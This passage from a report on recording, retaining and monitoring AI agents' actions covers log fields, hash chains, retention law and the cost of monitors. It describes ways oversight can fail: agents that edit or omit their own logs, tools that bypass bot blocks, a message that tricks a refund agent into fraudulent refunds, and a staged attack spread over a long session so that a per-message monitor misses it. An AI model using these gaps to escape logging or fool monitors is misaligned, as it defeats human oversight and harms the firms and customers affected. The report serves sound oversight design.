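Some questions require a language model to read the records, such as whether an agent's claim had any support in the files it had seen. Zheng and Yang recommend first filtering the records by properties that take little computation to check, such as error codes or running time, so the model reads as little as possible. They also suggest saving the model's answers for later searches. A saved answer can go out of date if the session continues or someone changes the question, so the system has to record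 what each answer was based on.

### Screenshots and video

Agents that operate a computer through its screen can produce far more data than agents that work with text. An ordinary screen has about two million pixels, so an uncompressed image of it takes up about 6 megabytes. Compressed screenshots vary a lot in size, but a reasonable assumption for a detailed page is 500 kilobytes, which is 500 times the size of an event record.

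If each of IDC's 217 billion actions came with one such screenshot, the images would take up about 108 petabytes a day. If only a tenth of the actions involved a screen, the images would still take up 11 petabytes a day, over eight times as much as all the new text.

Video of agents' screens would need more storage. About 60 million of IDC's agents would have to be running at any moment. Recording all their screens at one megabit a second, a modest rate for video, would produce about 650 petabytes a day. That is about 240 exabytes a year, or about 5% of the storage that manufacturers are likely to ship to data centres in 2029.

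A system can use less storage by saving only the parts of the screen that changed, because most of the screen stays the same from one action to the next. It can also record the text and buttons on a page instead of a picture of them, although an investigator might then miss something visible only in the picture.

Sessions where the agent never uses a screen can also contain images, because Xiao and colleagues' tool turns old text results into pictures. A log could keep the much smaller original text, but that would not show what the model was able to read. A model could reproduce over 95% of the characters when the images used a quarter as many tokens as the text, but only 58% when they used a tenth as many. If an agent misread a blurred name and deleted the wrong file, a reviewer would see the correct name in the original text and no sign of the misreading.

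## Deciding what to record, and finding agents that leave no record

A firm can easily afford to keep a one-kilobyte record of every action its agents take. A kilobyte holds about 170 words, which is plenty if they are well chosen. The record must allow someone who was not there to work out what the agent did, on whose behalf and with whose permission.

### The fields of an event record

Suppose an online shop uses one agent to chat with customers and another to pay refunds. The record of one refund might look like this:

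| Field | Sample entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 December 2026, 14:30:00.123 UTC | Putting events in order |
| Agent and version | refund-agent-17, version 2.1.0 | Finding the agent's other actions, and checking whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Model requested and model used | Both "model A" | Finding every action that involved a faulty model |
| Person and firm responsible | Refunds manager, Example Shoes Ltd | Knowing whom to ask |
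| Authority used | Refund policy 3.2 (limit £200), payment key 0417 | Checking that the agent had permission |
| Action | Pay refund | Knowing what the agent did |
| Target | Order 58213, £45 | Undoing the action if it was wrong |
| Result | Success, bank reference 99172 | Matching the record with the bank's |
| Session | 8c1e-02 | Finding the steps before and after |
| Parent agent | chat-agent-4, session 8c1e-01 | Tracing the instruction back to its origin |

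The authority field is easy to get wrong. A record of the payment key shows what the agent was able to do, but the key probably works for a refund of any size, so an investigator also needs the policy to see which refunds the agent was allowed to make.

The two model names can differ. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Messy Middle*, sent 60 of Claude Code's requests through a gateway, a program that passes requests from agents to models. According to the gateway's log, MiniMax-M2.7 handled all 60. Claude Code's own log listed a Claude model every time, because the gateway had switched models without Claude Code registering the change.

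Cloud companies publish shorter lists. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, recommends recording the time, the agent, the session, the type of operation, the reason for the decision, the outcome and a number that links related records. The list leaves out the person responsible, the authority and the target. AWS also warns against logging only errors. An agent that sends customer data to the wrong address may never produce an error, and its log would show only successes.

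### OpenTelemetry's common vocabulary

Records from different products are hard to combine if each product has its own name for the same field. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names and formats for records of software activity. Its basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a link to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry calls a set of linked spans a "trace" even if it contains none of the text the model read, so a firm with OpenTelemetry traces may not have full traces.

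OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define names for creating an agent, calling an agent and running a tool. They also define fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation. For creating or calling an agent, the only fields that every span must have are the operation and the model's provider. The agent's identifier is needed only "if applicable", so a log can follow the conventions without identifying the agent. Software records the messages and standing instructions only if somebody turns that recording on.

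The conventions are still in development. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI systems, described them in August 2026 as a common vocabulary rather than a finished schema. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing logging software to keep the old field names by default, so a firm with several tools may have to translate between versions.

Some products already use the vocabulary. Honeycomb, a company that sells log analysis, notes that Claude Code can report in OpenTelemetry's format and fills in many of the fields. For other software, someone has to add the reporting at the right places in the code and maintain it as the code changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that this takes substantial engineering time for each new framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much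 of the work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code.

### When to keep a full trace

The sample record shows that an agent paid a £45 refund within its limit, but not why. The customer may have returned the shoes, or may have typed a message that tricked the chat agent into approving a refund. The agent may also have misread the order. A full trace would usually show which of these happened, because it contains the customer's messages and the order as the agent saw it.

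Hou and colleagues give a similar example from coding. The token count alone is not enough to tell whether a request with 10,000 input tokens succeeded, was one of a series of failed retries, or was blocked by a policy.

A record of the model's reasoning can show what the agent was trying to do. Without it, an investigator sees only the inputs and outputs and has to guess how one led to the other. The reasoning matters most when the action itself looks normal. It is imperfect evidence, since a model can write an explanation that does not match what drove its choice, but it is often the only evidence of intent.

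Many firms cannot get an agent's reasoning, because products such as Claude Code and Codex encrypt it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied the public documentation of 30 widely used agent products and found that ten provide detailed traces of the agent's actions with visible reasoning. Another six show only a summary of the reasoning, without details of the tool calls.

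Privacy is a better reason than storage for discarding text. Full traces can contain passwords, customers' details and unreleased source code, while the new text from an average coding action takes up only about 6 kilobytes. A firm might therefore keep full traces only for sessions in which an agent did something irreversible.

That rule would keep more than it seems to. Anthropic found that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls looked irreversible. If these calls were spread evenly, the chance that a session contains at least one would be:

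- 25 calls, the median in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions: 1 − 0.992²⁵ = 18%
- 101 calls, the mean: 1 − 0.992¹⁰¹ = 56%

Long sessions also contain most of the text, so the firm could keep more than half of all the text. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower that share.

A firm also can't apply the rule until the session is over. OpenTelemetry asks software to supply the operation, provider, model and server address at the start of each span so that a system can decide immediately whether to keep the span. But a firm can't use those fields to predict that an agent will delete the wrong database 20 minutes later, so it has to hold the full text of every session for a while and then choose what to keep.

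### Making records hard to alter

Whoever controls a log can usually edit it, and that may include an agent with wide access to the computer it runs on. A *hash chain* makes edits visible by storing in each record a fingerprint of the record before it. The fingerprint is a fixed-length number that a hash function computes from the record's data.

Real hash functions are too laborious to work out by hand, but a simplified version shows the principle. It adds the amount of a refund to ten times the previous record's fingerprint, divides the sum by 97 and keeps the remainder as the new record's fingerprint.

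| Record | Refund | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £150 | 0 | 150 = 1 × 97 + 53 | 53 |
| 2 | £120 | 53 | 120 + 530 = 650 = 6 × 97 + 68 | 68 |
| 3 | £80 | 68 | 80 + 680 = 760 = 7 × 97 + 81 | 81 |

Suppose somebody changes the first refund from £150 to £15. The fingerprint of record 1 becomes 15, but record 2 still contains 53, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice the mismatch. To hide the change, the forger has to put 15 in record 2, which changes that record's fingerprint to 76, and then put 76 in record 3. The final fingerprint is now 64 instead of 81.

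The toy function is easy to cheat. Replacing £150 with £53 would leave every fingerprint unchanged, because both amounts have the same remainder. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody has published a practical way to find two different records with the same fingerprint.

Even with SHA-256, a forger who can rewrite the whole log can alter a record and recalculate the chain from that point. A forger can also delete the last few records and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. Both tricks fail if somebody else holds a copy of the final fingerprint and the number of records.

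Write-once storage protects the records by preventing changes to them. AWS recommends the strictest mode of its Object Lock setting for logs that a firm may need as evidence. The firm then has to trust the storage company, whereas a hash chain lets an outsider check any copy of the log. The two methods work well together.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for agents' logs that combines event records with hash chains. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its only author is Raza Sharif of the company CyberSecAI. The first page is marked "Standards Track", the status Sharif wants, but this is an individual proposal and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard. The current version dates from August 2026 and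 expires on 19 February 2027.

The rule for the chain is

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1)))).

JCS is a fixed way of writing out a record. Without it, two programs could list the same fields in different orders and get different fingerprints. "Hex" means the software writes the result as 64 letters and digits.

According to Sharif, processing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds. IDC's forecast implies 2.5 million actions a second in 2029, and processing and signing a record of each would keep about 5,000 processor cores busy worldwide, which is very little computing power.

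The August version also covers when software writes the record. A record made after a payment cannot prove that anyone checked the agent's permission first, so when the system blocks a decision or refers it to a person, the draft requires it to record that before any action takes place. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, any action that changes something outside the agent needs one record before and another after, which doubles the number of records for such actions.

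An agent may write its own log at the draft's two lowest levels of trust. At higher levels, a separate program such as a gateway should write the log, because an agent could leave things out. Sharif also suggests keeping a second copy in storage that accepts new records but no changes, controlled by someone other than the agent's operator. Comparing the two copies every hour or day should reveal any difference.

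To protect privacy, the draft bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and replaces them with hashes, which creates a problem for investigators. In its main example, an agent transfers £500 in a session lasting 1.2 seconds. The six records show that the agent screened the payment against a sanctions list, approved it and called the payment tool. The amount appears only under "cost estimate", and the recipient doesn't appear at all, because the log contains only a hash of the payment details. The draft also has no standard field for the person the agent acted for.

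An investigator could recover the recipient if the firm kept the original details in a separate system, which the draft allows but does not require. The hash would then prove that nobody had changed them. Hashing something short gives little privacy on its own. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so someone who knows the other payment details can use a computer to try every number quickly.

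If someone has a legal right to have a record erased, the system replaces its contents with a notice and keeps the original hash so that the chain still passes the checks. A forger could use the same kind of notice to hide a theft, so someone has to check that each deletion followed a genuine request.

### Who can see an agent's actions

A hash chain can prove that nobody has changed the records, but it cannot prove that every action was recorded. Hou and colleagues followed 51 coding-agent sessions over 93 days and found that the gateway had recorded only 91 of the agents' 6,775 requests to models. The other 6,684 (98.7%) came from agents that had logged in through a subscription and bypassed the gateway. Those requests appeared only in logs on the developers' own machines.

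The percentage comes from one small group, so it is weak evidence about other firms. The mechanism is common, though, because people often pay for Claude Code and Codex by subscription. The two kinds of log are also hard to combine because they share no request number. Hou and colleagues match entries by time, token count and model name, and have not yet measured how often this produces wrong matches. The method could fail on the 60 requests for which the logs had different model names, unless the gateway also recorded the model name the agent requested.

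Each company involved sees a different part of what an agent does. The table below draws on Hou and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry*, which describes the records that one commercial gateway can export.

| Who | What they can record | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and replies for its own models | Effects of an action that never appear in a later prompt |
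| Firm running the agent | All messages, tool calls and results, if it installs logging | Agents that staff run through their own accounts |
| Gateway | Prompts, replies, token counts and costs | Requests that bypass it, and commands on the user's machine |
| Tool operator | Requests to its own tool, and the results | The user's instructions and the agent's other actions |
| Cloud company renting out chips | How much computing a customer uses, and when | What the agents are doing |

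The firm running the agent is best placed to see what it does, but it may have built the agent on another company's platform. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, which sells tools for building business agents. HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use an agent, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model.

### Identifiers for agents

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier is a label on an agent's requests or other outputs. Its designers must decide which outputs carry it, who can read it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent was involved. It could also link to an "agent card" listing the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible.

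Chan and colleagues give the example of a financial scam. Victims report the transactions to a regulator, who uses the agent's identifier to find its card and asks the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. Without an identifier, the regulator might have only a web address and a time.

Identifiers would also help with monitoring, because some problems are visible only across several agents. One agent raising a price is normal business, but a monitor that can tell agents apart might notice many of them raising prices together. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping more detailed activity logs where the risk is higher. Both the company running the agent and the tool operator could keep logs. The company's logs may better show how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, while the operator's may show more about the effects of the tool itself.

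Developers had built only some of this by the end of 2025, when Staufer and colleagues stopped collecting data:

- 7 of the 30 products published a stable name and a range of internet addresses, which websites could use to recognise them.
- 6 presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.
- 21 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.
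- 1, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

The signature is the strongest of these measures. Any program can copy another's name, but only someone with OpenAI's private key can produce a valid signature, which a website checks using a public key. The signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT Agent but does not identify the user who gave the instruction, so it covers only part of what Chan and colleagues proposed.

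Twelve products gave customers no way to monitor usage, or only notified them when they reached a limit. For many business products, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether customers could monitor individual runs.

Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so these figures describe only documentation. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries in their index. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Some products may therefore have better logging than the index suggests. But the index covers popular products, mostly from large companies, and smaller developers may well document less.

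### Agents on private machines

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) and run an agent without a model provider or a gateway. The software may still keep a log, but the user can switch off logging or delete the log.

Large groups of such agents would be hard to hide. At the efficiency Nvidia reported for its GB300 chips, a million agents would need about 16 megawatts for the chips alone, and most people who wanted that much computing power would have to rent it. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could ask these customers to show that they have logging or identifiers in place. But a thousand agents would need only about 17 chips, which a small firm could own.

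The agents still have to use other people's websites and services, whose operators keep their own logs. A bank could refuse any agent without an identifier from a company it trusts. An agent can get round this by using the bank's ordinary website as a person would, and some developers advertise this ability. Staufer and colleagues found that Browser Use, one of the 30 products, is marketed as able to get past systems that block bots.

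Refusing unidentified agents also has a drawback. If only a few large companies could issue accepted identifiers, everyone would have to use those companies' agents and put up with their logging. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, independent issuer, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for risky services, such as scientific platforms that handle dangerous pathogens.

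### Unregistered agents inside firms

An agent can be properly logged on an employee's laptop without the firm knowing it exists. The usual remedy is an inventory of agents, such as the registry in Microsoft's Agent 365. An inventory based on employees' reports will miss any agents they don't report, so the firm has to compare it with other evidence, such as network traffic to model providers, software on company computers, access keys and expense claims for AI subscriptions.

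Surveys of managers can't give a reliable number, because managers can't count agents they don't know about. Comparing two independent lists can give a better estimate, using a method biologists developed for counting fish. Suppose a firm's registry contains 1,000 agents, and a scan of its network finds 500, of which 300 are in the registry. The registry seems to cover 300 ÷ 500 = 60% of agents, so the total is about 1,000 ÷ 0.6 = 1,667. That makes about 667 unregistered agents, including 467 that the scan also missed.

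The method assumes that registered and unregistered agents are equally easy for the scan to find. But an agent on a personal laptop is likely to be missing from both lists, so the true total would probably be higher than the estimate.

Looking for unregistered agents also means looking at what employees do. Hou and colleagues warn that managers could use the same data to rank or watch individual developers. They propose that developers choose whether to take part, that managers see only figures for groups, and that firms ban using the data to rate individuals.

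### Chains of agents that cross firms

Suppose a shop's agent orders stock from a supplier's agent, which books a delivery with a transport company's agent. If the goods go to the wrong city, each firm's log may be complete but cover only that firm's part of the transaction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. In each successive situation, a single firm can apply fewer of the necessary controls.

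Joining the logs is technically fairly simple. The shop's agent can attach a number to its order, and every later agent can copy that number into its own records. Cloudflare's gateway already accepts such a number, along with one for the parent operation. Sharif's draft includes a delegation record, which names the agent receiving the task and can list the limits placed on it.

Getting every firm to take part is harder. Another company's agent can drop the number, or its owner may refuse to share the log. If each of four firms keeps a usable record and hands it over nine times out of ten, an investigator will get the whole chain in 0.9⁴ = 66% of cases. A firm can make a complete chain more likely by agreeing on shared numbers and access to logs before its agents start trading, but on the open internet its agents may deal with companies it has never heard of.

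## Deciding how long to keep the records

If the volume of new records is the same every day,

data held = daily volume × retention period.

Zheng and Yang's estimate of 35 petabytes a day for a one-gigawatt data centre is probably much too high, so it can serve as a worst case. The table also includes the records of IDC's billion business agents.

| What the owner keeps | Per day | 30 days | 180 days | 7 years |
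|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event records, IDC's agents | 217 TB | 6.5 PB | 39 PB | 0.55 EB |
| New text only, IDC's agents | 1.3 PB | 39 PB | 234 PB | 3.3 EB |
| One-gigawatt site, 20-fold compression | 1.75 PB | 53 PB | 0.3 EB | 4.5 EB |
| One-gigawatt site, uncompressed | 35 PB | 1.1 EB | 6.3 EB | 89 EB |

Hard disks to store seven years of the site's requests uncompressed would cost about $1.3 billion at $15 per terabyte. Compressing the requests would reduce that to $67 million, which the owner of a gigawatt of AI chips could easily afford.

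Long retention costs less than the formula suggests while volumes are growing, because there are few old records compared with new ones. If the volume grows by a factor of *g* each year and the owner keeps records for *T* years, then

data held = V × (1 − g^(−T)) ÷ ln g,

where V is a year's records at the current rate. With 3.3-fold growth, six months of records take up as much space as 137 days at the current rate, and seven years take up as much as 306 days. Keeping records 14 times as long therefore needs only 2.2 times the space. But if growth stops, the archive will go on filling until it holds seven full years at the higher rate.

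### Legal duties to keep records

The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, contains the most direct duties to log what agents do. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people spot risks, notice major changes to the system and monitor how it works. The law lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The article doesn't require a full trace, so well-designed event records could be enough for many agents.

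"Lifetime" refers to how long the system must be able to record events. Article 19 sets how long the company that supplies the system must keep the logs, and Article 26 does the same for the firm that uses it. Each company must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period.

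Under *Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the supplier must keep technical documentation, quality management papers, certification decisions and similar documents for ten years after the system goes on the market. People sometimes misread this as a ten-year rule for logs.

Many agents will fall outside all of these rules. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but the online shop's refund agent probably would not.

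The logging duties do not apply yet, even for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The original date for the sensitive uses was 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

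Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly later. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption may not last long for agents, because a firm that keeps replacing the underlying model will struggle to argue that the design is the same.

The same amendments let the EU's AI Office order some companies to keep any data the office needs to check compliance. This power covers AI systems when the same company makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, which would include many of the leading labs' agents. A company that normally deletes its records after 30 days might have to stop deleting them at short notice.

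Some older rules cover automated actions. In the EU, a firm that uses high-frequency trading algorithms must keep time-ordered records of every order the algorithms place, including cancelled ones, for five years. The AI Act leaves such rules in place. Financial institutions must keep their high-risk systems' logs as part of the documentation that financial law requires, so six months may be far too short for them.

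In US health care, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. This activity includes an agent opening a patient's file. The rule also requires them to keep certain documentation for six years, but it is unclear on whether this includes raw activity logs, so keeping the logs for six years is the cautious choice.

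California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two US state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models), require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither contains a general duty to log what deployed agents do, though a developer without logs would find it hard to report an incident accurately.

### Reasons to delete records

The GDPR allows a firm to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires, but it doesn't specify a number of days. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A firm needs a specific reason to keep personal data for longer, and the hope that old logs will be useful is unlikely to be enough. If the agent is not high-risk, the firm has to justify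 the first six months as well.

Full traces are the hardest to justify keeping because they contain whatever the agent read. An agent that opens a customer's file to check one date may copy the whole file into its trace. AWS recommends removing personal data before the log reaches storage, since afterwards every use of the log raises a data protection problem. But this can also remove evidence. If a customer tricked an agent by pretending to be somebody else, an investigator may need the name they typed.

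Write-once storage makes mistakes harder to correct. In the strictest mode, nobody can delete a record before its lock expires, so a password that the filter missed could stay there for years.

Keeping records for longer also makes it easier for an employer to build a detailed picture of each employee's work. To limit this, Hou and colleagues propose that firms restrict how long they keep raw transcripts and let each developer withdraw from data collection at any time. EU employers will have to tell workers before using a high-risk AI system in the workplace, but this notice need not include how long the employer will keep the logs.

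A thief who copies a seven-year archive gets about 85 times as much text as one who copies a 30-day archive with the same daily volume. Unlike a stolen password, which becomes useless once it is changed, a stolen medical history can never be made private again.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations it had told users it would delete. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing the company for copyright infringement, and they argued that deleted chats might show people using ChatGPT to get at articles behind a paywall. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued the order because she was concerned that evidence could disappear, as CyberInsider's *US court orders OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT logs indefinitely* reports.

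According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the free version of ChatGPT, most paid versions and the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to OpenAI's models. The order therefore applied to text from many customers' agents. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI stored the preserved data separately and let only a small legal and security team see it.

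OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but complied while it appealed. The two sides later agreed that OpenAI's duty to preserve new data would end on 26 September 2025. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had identified, wherever the users were.

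For more than four months, a court order overrode OpenAI's normal 30-day deletion schedule. A firm can choose a short retention period, but it can't promise that a court won't extend it.

The news organisations also wanted to examine the logs. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* states that The Times initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations, that the plaintiffs later asked for 120 million, and that OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI estimated, according to The Decoder, that preparing 20 million would take about 12 weeks and 120 million about 36, because staff had to retrieve the logs from an offline system and process them manually. At the faster rate, 1.4 billion would take about eight years. OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the difficulty, but retrieving old records can take far more work than storing them.

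OpenAI then tried to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' articles and books. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce all 20 million. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, explains that even unrelated chats could help show whether ChatGPT competes with the plaintiffs' work. Stein accepted that users had a real interest in privacy, but thought that the small sample size, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the logs protected it well enough. In March, Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

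The New York Times has since accused OpenAI of making billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them (*NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026*, 2026). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted by Crane-Newman (*Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*). In August, it told the court that it had not violated a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

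A firm that compresses its logs should make sure it can still search them. It also needs a way to stop automatic deletion for particular users or sessions as soon as a lawsuit seems likely, since US courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept. Without that control, the firm may have to stop all deletion.

### What model providers keep

A firm whose own logs are incomplete might hope that the model provider has a copy. The published terms of three large providers in 2025 suggest that any copy would usually be gone within weeks:

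| Service | How long the provider kept the text |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deleted the chat, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | As long as the customer's administrators chose, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs |
| OpenAI API with zero retention | OpenAI did not log it |
| Google's Gemini API | 55 days, to detect abuse |
| Anthropic's Claude, consumer versions | Until the user deleted the chat, then up to 30 days, or up to five years if the user allowed training on it |
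| Claude, chats flagged for breaking the rules | Up to two years |

These terms have exceptions. For example, OpenAI can keep text longer if the law requires it, and some API features store conversations for as long as the customer wants.

Zero retention gives the strongest privacy protection against the provider. The 2025 order did not affect customers with zero retention because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. But if one of their agents causes harm, OpenAI will have no prompts or replies to help explain it, and a customer who also keeps no logs may have no evidence at all.

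The customer therefore has to do its own logging. If it uses a high-risk system in the EU, it will have to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, even if the provider retains no data.

### A schedule with several retention periods

Since different records have different uses, a single retention period will be too short for some and too long for others. AWS suggests 7 to 14 days for debugging logs, 30 to 90 days for logs used to investigate incidents, and one to seven years for compliance logs. A firm with many agents could adapt this as follows:

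| Record | Retention period | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Event records, with reference numbers instead of names | One to seven years, depending on the industry | Audits, legal claims and tracing old actions |
| Full traces | 30 days | Explaining recent failures |
| Sessions that an automated monitor has flagged as possibly harmful | Until someone reviews them, then two years if the problem was real | Investigation and preventing a repeat |
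| Anything a court or regulator has told the firm to keep | Until the court or regulator releases it | Evidence |

The first row still involves personal data if the firm can match the reference numbers to people. But the firm can restrict access to the list of names, and a record that an agent refunded £45 on order 58213 is much less revealing than the conversation that led to it.

Seven years of event records for IDC's billion agents would take up 554 petabytes. Thirty days of full traces, with each piece of text saved once, would add 39 petabytes. If monitors flagged 1% of the text and firms kept the flagged text for two years, that would add 9.5 petabytes. Hard disks for the total of about 600 petabytes would cost $9 million. Event records would take up over 90% of the space, even though each one is small, because firms would keep them for so much longer.

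### A harm discovered a year later

Suppose a customer of the online shop finds a message that gets the chat agent to approve refunds for shoes nobody has returned. The message spreads, and 300 people use it in December 2026. Every refund is within the £200 limit, so no monitor flags the sessions. An accountant notices the missing stock in December 2027.

The event records would still exist, and an investigator could use them to list every refund, match each one with the bank's records, find which version of the agent approved it and identify the chat session that led to it. The shop's stock records would show which shoes never came back. The shop could then work out how much it had lost and perhaps recover some of the money.

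But the shop would have deleted the customers' messages in January 2027, along with the model's replies and the order details the agent saw. If the model provider kept its own copy for 30 days, that copy would be gone too. The investigator couldn't tell why the agent had approved the refunds, and no one could replay the sessions to test a fix, so the same message might still work.

Keeping a random 1% of full traces for two years would help with a problem this common. The chance that at least one of the 300 sessions was in the sample is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 20 people had used the trick, the chance would be 18%, and for a single serious incident it would be 1%.

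The other remedy is to keep all traces for longer. How much this helps depends on how quickly problems come to light. Suppose half of all harms surface within 90 days, half of the remainder in the next 90 days, and so on. The share discovered while the full trace still exists would be:

- 21% with 30 days' retention
- 75% with 180 days' retention
- 94% with a year's retention

Keeping the records of all of IDC's agents for a year instead of 30 days would require about 436 petabytes more space, or $6.5 million of hard disks. The firm would find it harder to justify holding so much personal data than to buy the disks. The shop could reasonably keep a year of traces from agents involved in refunds, because it needs them to detect fraud. It could delete traces after 30 days if they come from an agent that only answers questions about shoe sizes.

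## Having machines read the records

A shop that deletes its full traces after 30 days has 30 days to notice anything wrong in them. Its staff can't read that much text, so they leave most of it to a *monitor*, an automated system that reads trajectories and scores them for problems. A high enough score produces a *flag*, a mark that the trajectory may need a closer look.

Many monitors are language models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by which parts of a session it sees, when it checks them and how it turns them into a score, usually from 1 to 10. The owner sets the threshold score for a flag. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but raises more false alarms.

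### What it costs to read a session

The cost of a monitor depends on how many tokens it reads and how many it writes. In Pramod and colleagues' formula,

cost = p_in × R + p_out × N × W

where R is the number of tokens the monitor reads over all its checks, W is the number it writes to give one score at each check, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. N is the number of scores the monitor averages at each check, which was five for some of the monitors they tested.

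When a session doubles in length, R doubles if the monitor reads each message once. If the monitor rereads the whole conversation at every message, R roughly quadruples, as it does for a log that saves every request in full.

To compare these costs with the agent's own, take the earlier example of a session with 200 turns of 500 tokens each, and suppose that in every turn the agent writes 100 tokens and its tools return 400. Let one unit be the price of an ordinary input token. Output tokens typically cost about five times as much, and many providers charge only about a tenth of the normal price for earlier text that the model has just processed. The agent's own cost is then:

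- New text: 80,000 tokens × 1 = 80,000 units
- Earlier text, reread: 9.95 million tokens × 0.1 = 995,000 units
- Text written: 20,000 tokens × 5 = 100,000 units

The total is 1.175 million units, and rereading accounts for 85% of it. A monitor that reads each message once avoids that expense. Pramod and colleagues put the price gap between tiers of models at roughly tenfold, so the table compares two monitors, one at the same price per token as the agent and one at a tenth of that price. Both write 20 tokens per check.

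| How the monitor reads | Tokens read | Cost at the agent's price | Cost at a tenth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message once | 100,000 | 10% of the agent's cost | 1% |
| Everything, once at the end | 100,000 | 9% | 0.9% |
| Everything so far, every ten turns, with the discount | 1.05 million | 17% | 1.7% |
| Everything so far, every turn, with the discount | 10 million | 95% | 9.5% |
| Everything so far, every turn, without the discount | 10 million | 860% | 86% |

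In Zhu and colleagues' data, a tool call cost about 9 cents, so a session of 200 calls would cost about $18. At that price, the cheapest monitors would add less than 20 cents to the session and the most expensive over $150.

These percentages don't change with the number of agents, so a firm that can afford to run a million agents can also afford a cheap monitor to read everything they do.

However, a monitor that reasons at length can be expensive even if it reads very little. Pramod and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning makes a monitor write ten to a hundred times as much. At 2,000 tokens per check, the written text alone would cost 1.7 times as much as the agent if the monitor and agent have the same price per token, or 17% as much if the monitor's price is a tenth of the agent's.

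### Evidence spread over a long session

A monitor that sees only one message at a time can miss harm that builds up gradually. In one of Pramod and colleagues' simulated sessions, a user splits an attack on a company into a series of smaller requests. At message 14, the agent drafts an email that seems to come from the company's IT department. Message 14 on its own could pass for a routine notice. The agent commits to sending the email at message 25, when it starts looking for employees' addresses. It then sends the email, collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68.

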